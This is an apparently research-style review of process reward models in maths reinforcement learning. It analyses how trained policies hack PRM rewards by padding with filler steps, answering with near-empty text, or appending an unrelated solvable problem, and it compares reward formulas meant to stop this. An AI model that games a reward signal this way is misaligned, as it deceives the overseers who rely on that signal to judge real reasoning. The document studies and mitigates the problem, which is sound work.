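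Reading order helps explain why the step gets a high score, but it may not be the whole cause. A left-to-right scorer could learn to give a low score to responses that end too early if its training data included them. PRM800K contains attempts at maths problems, so a PRM trained on it has probably seen very few labelled responses that only say thank you. A verifier reward removes the advantage of a non-answer more directly, because an empty response cannot match the known answer.

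*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A policy trained only on the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B came to answer every problem with just a sentence promising to solve it step by step, which also contains no errors.

### Solving a different problem

The generative PRMs in *ScalePRM* end with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. That verdict should be "no" for an empty answer, and the paper does not list empty answers among its exploits. It does report that the policy can get a "yes" by attempting the given problem and then appending an unrelated problem that it can solve.

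In the paper's example, Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop, and the question is how many minutes the outing takes at a certain speed. The policy correctly computes her slower speed as 2.5 kilometres per hour, but submits 2.5 as the final answer instead of 204 minutes. The response then multiplies a two-entry matrix by −1/2, boxes the result, and repeats the same exercise. The PRM gave this response the full reward of 1.0.

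The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, received its reward only from the PRM's verdict, with no verifier. The exploit drove the training reward to 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps with two kinds of generative PRM, one that wrote out reasons for its marks and one that gave only the marks. Accuracy on MATH-500 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions fell to near zero. With a third scorer, which judged only the final answer, the run suddenly collapsed at about step 400.

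The PRM was supposed to answer "yes" only when a response correctly solved the question, but it also did so when the response merely contained a correct solution, in this case to a matrix exercise added at the end. Writing out reasons did not prevent this. *ScalePRM* then withheld the reward unless a response had exactly one answer field, one boxed result and no text after the answer. These rules block the added exercise but do not make the PRM better at judging mathematics.

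### What the scorers miss before any training

Training reveals a PRM's blind spot only if the policy happens to find it, so Tiwari and colleagues also edited solutions and measured how the PRMs' scores changed. They used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked the first error. A separate automated check confirmed that each edit had the intended effect, and the researchers reviewed pairs with large score changes by hand.

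They tested two PRMs with 7 billion parameters. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, and they used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score. The table gives the average change in score for each kind of edit.

| Edit | Example | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Compute the sum" becomes "Add together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
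| More words | A one-line division gets a long explanation | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | The explanation loses its introductory phrases | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | The result comes before the reason | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | A solution about walking to work, under a question about rope | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | The PRM receives only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |
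| Numbers changed in the question | The question says 8 miles, the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added | "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The first four edits leave the mathematics unchanged, and the scores barely move, as they should. Since making an existing step wordier does not raise the score on ordinary solutions, the reward for padding must come from adding steps. A policy may still find unusual wordings that raise the score during training, as one did in the same paper's training experiment.

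The last four edits should all lower the score, except perhaps removing the question, which a reader can often guess from the solution. The two PRMs fail on different edits. The Qwen PRM's scores usually drop sharply for mismatched numbers and invented assumptions, but for assumptions, many scores drop by the full 1.0 while a substantial group hardly changes. The Skywork PRM's scores drop less for both edits. Its smaller drop for invented assumptions may partly be because it estimates the chance of a right answer, which an unnecessary assumption can leave intact.

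The paper's results for unrelated questions conflict. In the text and the plotted distributions, Skywork's score typically drops by about 0.8 and Qwen's stays about the same. But the average drop is larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20), and with a standard deviation of 0.25, Skywork's average is hard to reconcile with a typical drop of 0.8. The paper therefore does not settle which PRM is better at detecting that a solution answers the wrong question. Either way, at least one of them gives high scores to many solutions to a different problem. The appended matrix exercise exploited the same weakness, though *ScalePRM* used a different scorer.

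The Qwen PRM checks some of the mathematics, but unevenly. Its score drops by 0.85 on average when someone changes the numbers in the question, even though the solution reads just as fluently. This supports a milder claim than Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent text more than they verify reasoning. Still, a policy needs to find only one kind of error or omission that the PRM misses to raise its reward without solving the problem. Text optimised to raise the score can also push a small PRM's score for flawed reasoning close to the maximum, although this worked much less well on the larger PRMs.

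### When a wrong step gets a high score

A PRM makes a false positive when it accepts an incorrect step and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that false positives are common and especially harmful. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 79% of incorrect steps, the generative ThinkPRM-7B 49%, and GPT-4o 42%. GenPRM-7B accepted only 26%, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct steps.

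The Qwen figure is compatible with that PRM's strong reactions to the errors that Tiwari and colleagues planted, because they took the lowest score in the whole solution. One suspicious step was therefore enough to bring the score down. PRMBench counts each incorrect step separately, which is closer to what matters when a reward reinforces steps one at a time.

Agrawal and colleagues partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of step labels are positive but only 14.2% of full solutions are correct, because a failed solution often contains many sound steps before its first error. A PRM trained on such data to label each step separately can do fairly well by tending to predict "correct".

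They use a known formula to show what this does to a policy. Suppose that a drift penalty of weight β holds the policy near the starting model. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty then gives each possible next step a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(score / β)

Suppose the starting model picks a correct step with probability 0.70 and a plausible wrong one with probability 0.30. The PRM scores the correct step 0.80 and the wrong one 0.95. With β = 0.1, the weight Gao and colleagues used, the calculation goes as follows.

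| Next step | Starting probability | Score | exp(score / 0.1) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2,981 | 2,087 | 34% |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.95 | 13,360 | 4,008 | 66% |

An error of 0.15 in the ranking has made a minority choice the most likely one. If the PRM had scored the wrong step 0.10, that step's new probability would be about 0.04%. A weaker penalty magnifies the error's effect. At β = 0.04, the wrong step's probability would reach 95%, and at β = 0.001, the weight in the main experiments by Cheng and colleagues and in *ScalePRM*, the step would be practically certain. A perfect optimiser would reach these limits with a reward on this one step. Real training stops short of them, and an outcome reward can lower the wrong step's probability.

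*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such a step. Halfway through a solution, the model required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, but the PRM scored the step 0.973. The study did not update the policy's parameters. It used beam search, which generates several possible next steps, keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores, and repeats.

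Song and colleagues attribute such scores to style, including step length and stock phrases. They searched the PRMs for internal features whose activity differed between high-scoring wrong steps and all other steps. Adjusting those features lowered the scores of the high-scoring wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the rest, while adjusting random features did almost nothing. With the selected features adjusted, average accuracy on MATH rose from 57.3% to 60.2%. The features are clearly related to the errors, but the comparison does not show that they represent style, because the two groups of steps also differed in correctness. The effect is also small, since a reduction of 0.04 would leave the impossible step with a score above 0.9.

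The claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives has a firm basis for choosing among finished solutions. Agrawal and colleagues consider a scorer that only accepts or rejects, and a program that picks one accepted response from a large number of samples. If the scorer accepts every correct response, the chance that the chosen one is correct can't rise above

p / [p + (1 − p) · α]

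where p is the share of correct responses and α is the share of wrong responses that the scorer accepts. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the ceiling is 46%, however many responses the program samples. A scorer that never accepts a wrong response but rejects many correct ones has no such ceiling, and the program just needs more samples.

That proof does not fully carry over to reinforcement learning. In the formula with exp(score / β), only the difference between the scores matters, so scoring the correct step too low can favour the wrong step just as much as scoring the wrong step too high. False negatives can therefore push the policy towards wrong steps as well as slow it down.

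The paper's training result gives the broader argument some support. Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen PRM on pairs of alternative next steps so that it learned to rank the correct one higher. This method, PRISM, cut the PRM's false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69% to 47% but raised its false-negative rate from 4% to 13%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each version of the PRM. The policy trained with the PRISM version scored higher on GSM8K (42.5% versus 31.2%), MATH-500 (15.8% versus 14.2%) and AMC (9.6% versus 3.6%). It scored slightly lower on two other benchmarks, and both policies scored zero on AIME. The results omit the policy's accuracy before training.

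### Is "learning to please the scorer" a fair description?

"Pleasing the scorer" is a convenient summary of behaviour that doesn't require the policy to know about the scorer or want a good mark. In these experiments, rollouts vary, partly by chance. Some contain an extra step, lack a blank line or end early, and if these earn more reward, the update makes them more likely. After many rounds, the policy's writing fits the scorer closely, even if nothing inside the policy represents the scorer.

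Selection alone can produce solutions with high scores and wrong steps. Song and colleagues' policies learned nothing from the PRM, yet beam search still returned such solutions. A policy can also exploit a reward that involves no separate scoring model. In a voting experiment in *ScalePRM*, the reward depended on agreement among 16 solutions to the same problem. Accuracy at first kept pace with verifier training, then collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

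When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding responses that a program flagged as repetitive, their policy began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program could not detect. This looks like evasion, but selection explains this case too, because the repetitive responses that still earned a reward were the ones that varied their wording.

These findings don't rule out that the policies had some representation of the scorer. Song and colleagues examined the inside of the PRMs, while the evidence about the policies comes from their outputs, rewards and accuracy. A study of intent could look for an internal signal in the policy that predicts the PRM's score separately from correctness. It could also tell the policy that a different scorer will grade it and see whether its answers change before any further training. Without such evidence, it is safer to accept Tiwari and colleagues' description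 that ordinary reinforcement learning finds these exploits without adversarial intent.

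## Why does the reward arithmetic make hacking pay?

In the *ScalePRM* runs, training with the same PRM produced padded solutions under one formula for combining step scores and single-step solutions under another. The PRM's mistakes determine which useless text scores well, but the formula determines how much the policy gains by writing more of it. Summing the scores rewards every extra step. Averages, caps and minimums remove most of that gain, though each leaves a smaller incentive to hack.

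### How many filler steps outweigh a right answer

Gao and colleagues gave the policy 5 for a right answer and up to 1 for each step. Dividing 5 by a filler step's score gives the number of such steps that earn more than a right answer:

- at 0.15 per step, 34 steps (34 × 0.15 = 5.10)
- at 0.90 per step, 6 steps (6 × 0.90 = 5.40)

Both scores are close to those that their PRM gave to real filler.

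On the fraction problem from the first section, the correct solution earned 8.86 under these weights and the faulty one earned 2.25. Adding eight filler steps with a reward of 0.90 each raises the faulty solution to 9.45, above the correct one. With a reward of 0.15 each, it takes 45 filler steps. A larger reward for right answers increases the number of filler steps needed but does not remove the problem. If a right answer earned 50, the policy would need 56 filler steps at 0.90 each to match that reward. The policy's response in the number-sequence example had more than 140 steps.

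The policy would get the highest reward by keeping its right answers and adding filler to them. Accuracy probably fell anyway because correctness became a small part of the reward. In a response with a return of 146.42, a right answer can account for at most 5 points. Adding 40 filler steps at 0.15 each raises the return by 6 points, so a long wrong response can get a higher reward than a short right one. Each step's return also includes the rewards for all later steps. An algebra mistake followed by a hundred filler steps at 0.15 each therefore has a return of more than 15, and training reinforces the mistake along with the filler.

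The drift penalty gives little protection against hacking. With β = 0.1, the penalty for making a step almost certain is 0.1 × ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the starting model gives the step. A filler step with a reward of 0.90 earns more than this penalty unless q is below about 1 in 8,000. With a reward of 0.15, q must be above about 22% for the step to earn more than the penalty, but language models tend to give high probabilities to text they have already repeated several times.

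The problem also occurs outside PRMs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards that language models write for other learning systems, notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or delayed endings.

 

### Averages and per-step penalties

Dividing the sum by the number of steps keeps the process reward between 0 and 1, so no amount of filler can add as much reward as a right answer, which is worth 5. A flat penalty for each step also reduces the reward for adding filler. The table shows only the process reward for the two solutions, with and without ten filler steps, using an illustrative flat penalty of 0.5 per step.

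| Response | Sum | Average | Sum with flat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.86 | 0.97 | 1.86 |
| Correct, plus ten steps at 0.98 | 13.66 | 0.98 | 6.66 |
| Correct, plus ten steps at 0.15 | 5.36 | 0.38 | −1.64 |
| Faulty solution | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Faulty, plus ten steps at 0.98 | 12.05 | 0.86 | 5.05 |

Both rules discourage filler scored at 0.15, but filler scored at 0.98 still raises the reward. Under the average, it dilutes the two bad steps and lifts the faulty solution from 0.56 to 0.86. Under the flat penalty, each such step still adds 0.48, and 14 of them give the faulty solution a higher total than the correct one, even counting the 5 that the correct one gets for its answer. A penalty close to 1 would prevent this, but then almost every useful step would also lower the total.

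A small gain in the average score can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts on a problem fail, and seven have an average score of 0.56 while a padded one has 0.86. The padded rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65. It would get the same advantage with a lead of only 0.01, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. On problems that the policy cannot solve, the PRM's scores therefore determine the whole update. This may partly explain why Blend, which averages step scores, lowered accuracy for Ye and colleagues.

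Gao and colleagues also applied these rules to their padded solutions. The flat penalty did no better than the raw sum at discouraging nonsense steps or a repeated middle step. When they repeated the solution's final sentence enough times, both the flat penalty and the average scored the padded version above the original. A plausible reason is that the final sentence correctly states the answer, so repeating it raises the average.

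*rePIRL* (2026) trains its PRM alongside the policy. To reduce reward hacking, it computes the PRM's own training loss from the average process reward instead of the sum.

### Clip: no step can earn more than zero

Clip, one of the two methods that Gao and colleagues proposed, changes each step's score in two moves. The first limits the score to a threshold η. This alone would not be enough, because each filler step could still earn up to η. The second subtracts η, so the most a step can earn is zero:

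clipped score = min(PRM score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, all four steps of the correct solution get a reward of 0. The faulty solution gets 0, 0, −0.80 and −0.70, for a total of −1.50. Adding ten filler steps that each score 0.98 changes neither total, and adding ten that each score 0.15 lowers the total by 7.5.

Under Clip, an extra step can lower the process reward but never raise it. The policy therefore has a mild incentive to write fewer steps, and an empty response gets the highest possible process reward, zero. The incentive to write a solution must come from the reward for a correct answer.

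### Delta: subtract the next step's score

Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next one. For a solution with K steps:

- steps 1 to K − 2 earn their own score minus the next step's score
- step K − 1 earns its own score
- step K earns nothing from the PRM, because the verifier already judges the answer

When these rewards are added up, the scores between the first and last steps cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last step's score doesn't appear at all, so the sum telescopes to the first step's score. The total reward is therefore that score plus the reward for a right answer, however many steps the response has.

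PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, rather than with the total. This return still includes the step's own score. The table shows both quantities for the fraction problem, excluding the reward for the answer.

| Step | Correct: score | Delta reward | Return from here | Faulty: score | Delta reward | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
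| 2 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The two solutions have the same total process reward, 0.98, so an algorithm that uses only the total, like standard GRPO, could not distinguish them. PPO can, because the return from step 3 is 0.95 in the correct solution and 0.10 in the faulty one. More generally, Gao and colleagues prove that the return for any step before the last is that step's PRM score plus the reward for a correct answer, regardless of later steps' scores.

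This stops filler from adding reward to earlier steps, but leaves a small incentive to write it. If the policy adds two filler steps scored at 0.98 after finishing a correct solution, instead of stopping, the first has a return of 0.98 on top of the 5 for the answer. Adding a hundred filler steps would not raise the process return of any of them above 0.98, so the gain from padding stays below the value of a right answer.

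Applying Clip first and then Delta also removes this remainder. Each step's return becomes its clipped score plus the reward for a correct answer, so a high-scoring filler step gets no more reward than stopping would.

### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

Delta resembles an older technique with a stronger guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer uses a potential, a number Φ assigned to every state the learner can be in. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

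γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the task.

A bicycle example shows why the subtraction matters. Klassen's lecture slides on this work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a rider who loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, the rider can gain points forever by riding back and forth, since a move forward gains 2 points and the move back loses only 1. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, the move back also takes away those 3 points, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment in which a simulated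 bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because only progress towards the goal affected its reward.

In a maths solution, the state is the question and the steps so far, and the PRM's latest score could serve as Φ. With γ = 1, the reward for each step is the new score minus the previous one. If the potential is zero at the end, the return from any step onward is any reward for a right answer minus the previous score. At step 3 of the fraction problem, the return is therefore −0.97 for both the correct and the incorrect version, before counting the answer. The PRM's score for step 3 affects when the reward arrives, but not which version earns more overall.

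Delta uses the same differences with the opposite sign and assigns them one step earlier. The score of step 3 is subtracted in the reward for step 2 and added in the reward for step 3. Summing the rewards from step 3 onward leaves out the subtraction, so the score of step 3 remains in the total. This lets Delta train the policy to favor steps with higher PRM scores, but for the same reason it lacks the guarantee and can reinforce a wrong step that the PRM scores highly.

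The guarantee also depends on the potential at the end of a response. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for an attempt with N moves, the extra rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The first state is the same whatever the policy does, so its potential cannot change the best policy, but the final state depends on the policy's choices, so its potential can. In one example, one ending has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With no discounting, the good ending earns 110 and the worthless one earns 1,000. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends fixes this.

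*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to a reward model for reasoning in GRPO. It sums the differences in potential over the whole response, so no intermediate sentence needs a score, and claims that the best policy stays the same. By Grześ's result, that claim fails if the reward model's score for the finished response stays in the sum. Setting the final potential to zero keeps the best policy unchanged, but then all rollouts on a question receive the same extra reward. Standard GRPO cancels that reward when it subtracts the group mean, so the shaping has no effect.

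Some recent work still recommends potentials as the default. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that bad outputs from a language model can change the best policy when its scores are used as general step-by-step rewards, and recommends that developers justify using them this way. For PRMs, a potential protects the policy from the PRM's errors but also prevents the PRM from making sound reasoning more valuable than a lucky answer.

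### What Clip and Delta gained

Gao and colleagues also tested the two methods separately on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with the same training and test problems as before.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| + process reward with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| + process reward with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| + process reward with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

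With greedy decoding on a test set of 5,000 problems, Clip alone solved 14 fewer problems than the outcome reward alone, Delta alone solved 5 more, and the two combined solved 43 more. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so even the combination's gain of 0.86 points is weak evidence of an improvement. The gains in sampled accuracy are somewhat larger, between 0.91 and 1.35 points. But the policy solved 61.70% of problems at least once in 16 attempts both with the outcome reward alone and with the combination, so the process reward made correct answers more frequent without clearly increasing the range of problems the policy could solve.

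Clip and Delta affect stability much more than accuracy. Using the raw sum harmed training within one epoch, while every run with Clip or Delta finished all five epochs with greedy accuracy above 30%.

### The minimum instead of the sum

Under the min-form rule that Cheng and colleagues introduced, training should maximise the expected value of the lowest step score, and this has consequences for each step's return. The worst step determines the value of the response. The steps before it led to it, so they share its score. The steps after it cannot change the minimum, so they receive nothing:

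- return of a step up to and including the worst one = the worst step's score
- return of a step after the worst one = 0

To avoid rewriting the training code, they get this result by reweighting the scores and then adding them up as usual. Each score is multiplied by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−score of step i / T) / [exp(−score of step 1 / T) + … + exp(−score of step n / T)]

This is a softmax over the negative scores, so lower scores get larger weights. The temperature T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. Summing from any step onwards then reproduces the rule above.

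This table uses invented scores for a five-step solution with one wrong step. The scale is like theirs, with wrong steps scoring below zero. The returns leave out the baseline and the reward for the answer.

| Step | PRM score | Return under the sum | Weight at T = 0.1 | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | under 0.001 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | under 0.001 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.5 | over 0.999 | −0.6 |
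| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | under 0.001 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | under 0.001 | 0.0 |

Under the sum, the wrong step has a positive return because two good steps follow it. Adding five filler steps at 0.6 would raise its return to 3.5. Under the minimum, its return stays at −0.6 even with the filler, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The minimum also keeps returns within the range of a single score, while the range of the sum grows with the number of steps.

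The sign of the scores affects which steps training discourages most. If scores ran from 0 to 1, a wrong step scored 0.10 and all the steps before it would get a return of 0.10, while later steps would get 0. Training would then discourage the steps after the mistake slightly more than the mistake itself.

The nine-step planning example from Cheng and colleagues shows the same difference. Under the sum, the three planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The fourth step scored 0.90, but its return is −0.17 because low-scoring steps follow. Under the softmax rule with T = 1, all nine returns are negative, and the first step with a negative score has the lowest, −0.32.

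The mixed run with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and so did a second sum-form run that used only process rewards. The corresponding min-form runs stayed stable past step 200, although this comparison covers only Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some min-form runs failed later, one at step 270 with process rewards alone and another at step 365 on a different model, with the weight of the process rewards doubled.

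The best temperature is less certain. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, T = 0.1 averaged 45.6 on five benchmarks, and both T = 0.01 and T = 1 averaged 42.8. The paper labels these as mixed-reward runs, but all five scores for T = 0.1 are identical to those in its main results for the run with process rewards only, so it is unclear whether the three runs used the same reward.

### A baseline that counts steps

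Even with the minimum step reward, the choice of baseline can make the reward depend on the number of steps again. This happened in the runs where the policy stopped writing blank lines, because Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the average step reward in the other rollouts, once for every step.

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and two responses each have a total process reward of 0.6 after reweighting. Counting from the first step, the process part of the advantage is

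- for a response with one step, 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5
- for a response with six steps, 0.6 − 6 × 0.1 = 0

The PRM scores both responses equally, but the update favours the one with a single step. As more rollouts merge their steps, the average reward per step rises, and the remaining long responses are penalised even more. With a negative baseline, the bias would favour extra steps instead, so its direction can depend on how well the policy is scoring.

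Their remedy is a token-level baseline. They average the returns over token positions in the other rollouts, dividing by the maximum response length instead of the actual length, and subtract the result once from each token's return, so the number of steps no longer multiplies the baseline. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey that adopts their diagnosis of the sum, warns that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. The step-level baseline did so even though it was meant only to reduce noise in the updates.

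### Does the minimum throw away too much?

In the five-step example, the minimum gives the two good opening steps the same return as the mistake and ignores the two good steps at the end. Ding, Lv and colleagues object in *PRPO* (January 2026) that this discards much of the PRM's information, especially its high scores. Their method, Process Relative Policy Optimization, uses every score without adding them up across steps.

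PRPO cuts each response at up to five places where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, at least ten tokens apart. The PRM scores each segment, and every token in a segment gets the advantage

(segment's score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome reward − group mean)

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Later segments do not affect earlier ones, and the policy cannot get more than six scores by writing more steps.

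A high PRM score can outweigh the verifier's outcome reward. Ding and colleagues set that reward to +1 or −1, so if half the rollouts in a group are right, the outcome part of a wrong rollout's advantage is −1. Any segment of that rollout with a PRM score above about 0.79 still gets a positive advantage, and any segment of a right rollout with a score below about 0.21 gets a negative one.

They compared the methods on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen2.5-Math models and, for PRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

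| Training method | 1.5B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome reward | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Outcome reward + average step score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Minimum rule | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO added to GRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| PRPO added to the average-score method | 66.0 | 70.6 |

PRPO with GRPO beat the minimum rule by one problem on the smaller model and three on the larger, differences that could easily be due to chance. When the 7B model had between 8 and 128 attempts per problem, the minimum rule was slightly ahead on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 and slightly behind on AIME 2025. The minimum rule may discard useful information, but these tests don't clearly show that this lowers accuracy. The rule is hard to exploit partly because it ignores high scores, which are how filler earns its reward.

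The team also stopped each run early at a different point, such as after 2 epochs for GRPO on the smaller model and after 10 for the minimum rule. All methods except the minimum rule penalized responses longer than 1,024 tokens, which discourages padding regardless of how the PRM's scores enter the reward.

PRPO depends heavily on where it cuts a response. With the same PRM and formula, cutting at random places reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 2.4%, and cutting into equal lengths reduced it to 29.8%. Ding and colleagues suggest that such segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any score either reinforces incorrect reasoning or suppresses correct reasoning. The PRM may also misjudge fragments that begin or end mid-sentence, since it learned from complete steps.

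### Another explanation for collapse

Ding and colleagues also explain why training on process rewards alone can reduce responses to short, meaningless strings. Suppose the first 20 tokens of a response have an average advantage of −0.2, and the next token has +1.5. The early tokens contribute −4 in total, more than the later token can make up for. Repeated updates make that opening less likely, so the policy reaches the good token less often. In general, they predict a decline when

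a × t > b

where −a is the average advantage of the first t tokens and b is the advantage of the token after them. They propose that this eventually leads the policy to end its responses early.

Cheng and colleagues' explanation requires the PRM to score empty answers highly. Ding and colleagues' explanation does not, because advantages are relative and even sound steps get negative values when they score below average. However, their mathematical argument assumes that the updates for different tokens barely interact and are about equally strong, and they call it incomplete because it doesn't specify how PRM scores are distributed. It also shows only that one particular opening becomes less likely. The policy could move to a different opening of the same length, unless stopping early has a higher advantage than the alternatives.

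The supporting evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses shrank to short, meaningless strings when it was trained with process rewards only, but both explanations predict this. A second experiment gives more direct evidence about the role of relative scores. When PRPO normalised the PRM's scores by the mean and standard deviation of the current rollouts, instead of a fixed mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.289, accuracy first rose and then dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch.

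Normalising scores by their current mean and standard deviation could penalise sound steps when the policy is already good. If most steps score close to 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a sound step at 0.90 gets a normalised score of −3. With the fixed constants, the same step gets +1.38. As the steps improve and their scores cluster, small differences have a larger effect, and training can suppress a necessary step because it scores slightly lower than the rest.

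## What does a widening gap between reward and accuracy show?

A widening gap between reward and accuracy means that the policy's scores are rising faster than its share of correct answers. In several runs this was a sign of reward hacking, but the gap can also widen without harming the policy. Reward and accuracy can even rise together while the reasoning gets no better. It is more useful to measure whether the process reward model still scores correct rollouts above incorrect ones on the same problem.

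### Proxy and gold curves

The best-known measurements of such a gap come from reward models that score whole responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies.

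The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The constant α describes the initial gains, and β describes how quickly they wear off. The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1) and brings the gold reward back to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times larger. Without a drift penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A policy that peaked at step 400 would therefore lose everything it had gained by about step 1,100. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher.

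The same formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should move from its starting model, given the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy.

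Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the gap between the proxy and gold curves as a sign of how much the policy had exploited the proxy. They could subtract one score from the other because they had put both on a common scale, setting the starting policy's average to zero on each and rescaling the proxy scores to match the gold model's preferences. A PRM score and an accuracy percentage have no such common scale.

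Even on a common scale, a wider gap did not always mean a worse policy. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model widened the gap but did not change the gold reward at a given distance from that model. Reinforcement learning also started with a wider gap than choosing the best of n responses, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

Random error in the proxy is enough to produce a harmless gap. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent error, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises the gold reward by

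gain in gold reward = gain in proxy score × gold variance / (gold variance + error variance)

If the two variances are equal, a 2-point gain in the proxy score brings a 1-point gain in gold reward, so the gap grows by 1 point even as the policy improves. This kind of error can't make the gold reward fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to policies moving towards responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores are less reliable. A widening gap with rising accuracy is therefore normal for an imperfect scorer, and a fall in accuracy is much stronger evidence of hacking.

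### A process reward that kept rising as success fell

Choudhury (2025) found a similar pattern with a PRM in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM learned from earlier rollouts to estimate, after each action, the chance of completing the task. It supplied the whole reward, apart from a drift penalty.

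With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the success rate on ALFWorld rose to 82%, then fell to 70% after step 400, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. ALFWorld's evaluation sets have fewer than 140 tasks each, so if the curve comes from one of them, the drop is about 16 tasks, which is more than chance would easily produce. The result is also easier to interpret than most because the policy had been succeeding on most tasks before it got worse, and the success rate does not depend on the PRM.

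Choudhury suspected that the PRM had seen too few rollouts and trained another on 70,000. For that PRM, the paper reports the policy's success rates but not the process reward, so the results don't show whether more data narrowed the gap. The success rates are also hard to compare, because the paper gives the same first-round result, 73.9%, once for 10,000 rollouts and once for 70,000.

A related experiment offers some support for using more data. In one run with 10,000 rollouts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed into the PRM's training targets an estimate based on 70,000 rollouts from another policy with a success rate of about 65%. With that PRM, success rose steadily to 82%. But this changed both the amount of data and what the PRM was estimating.

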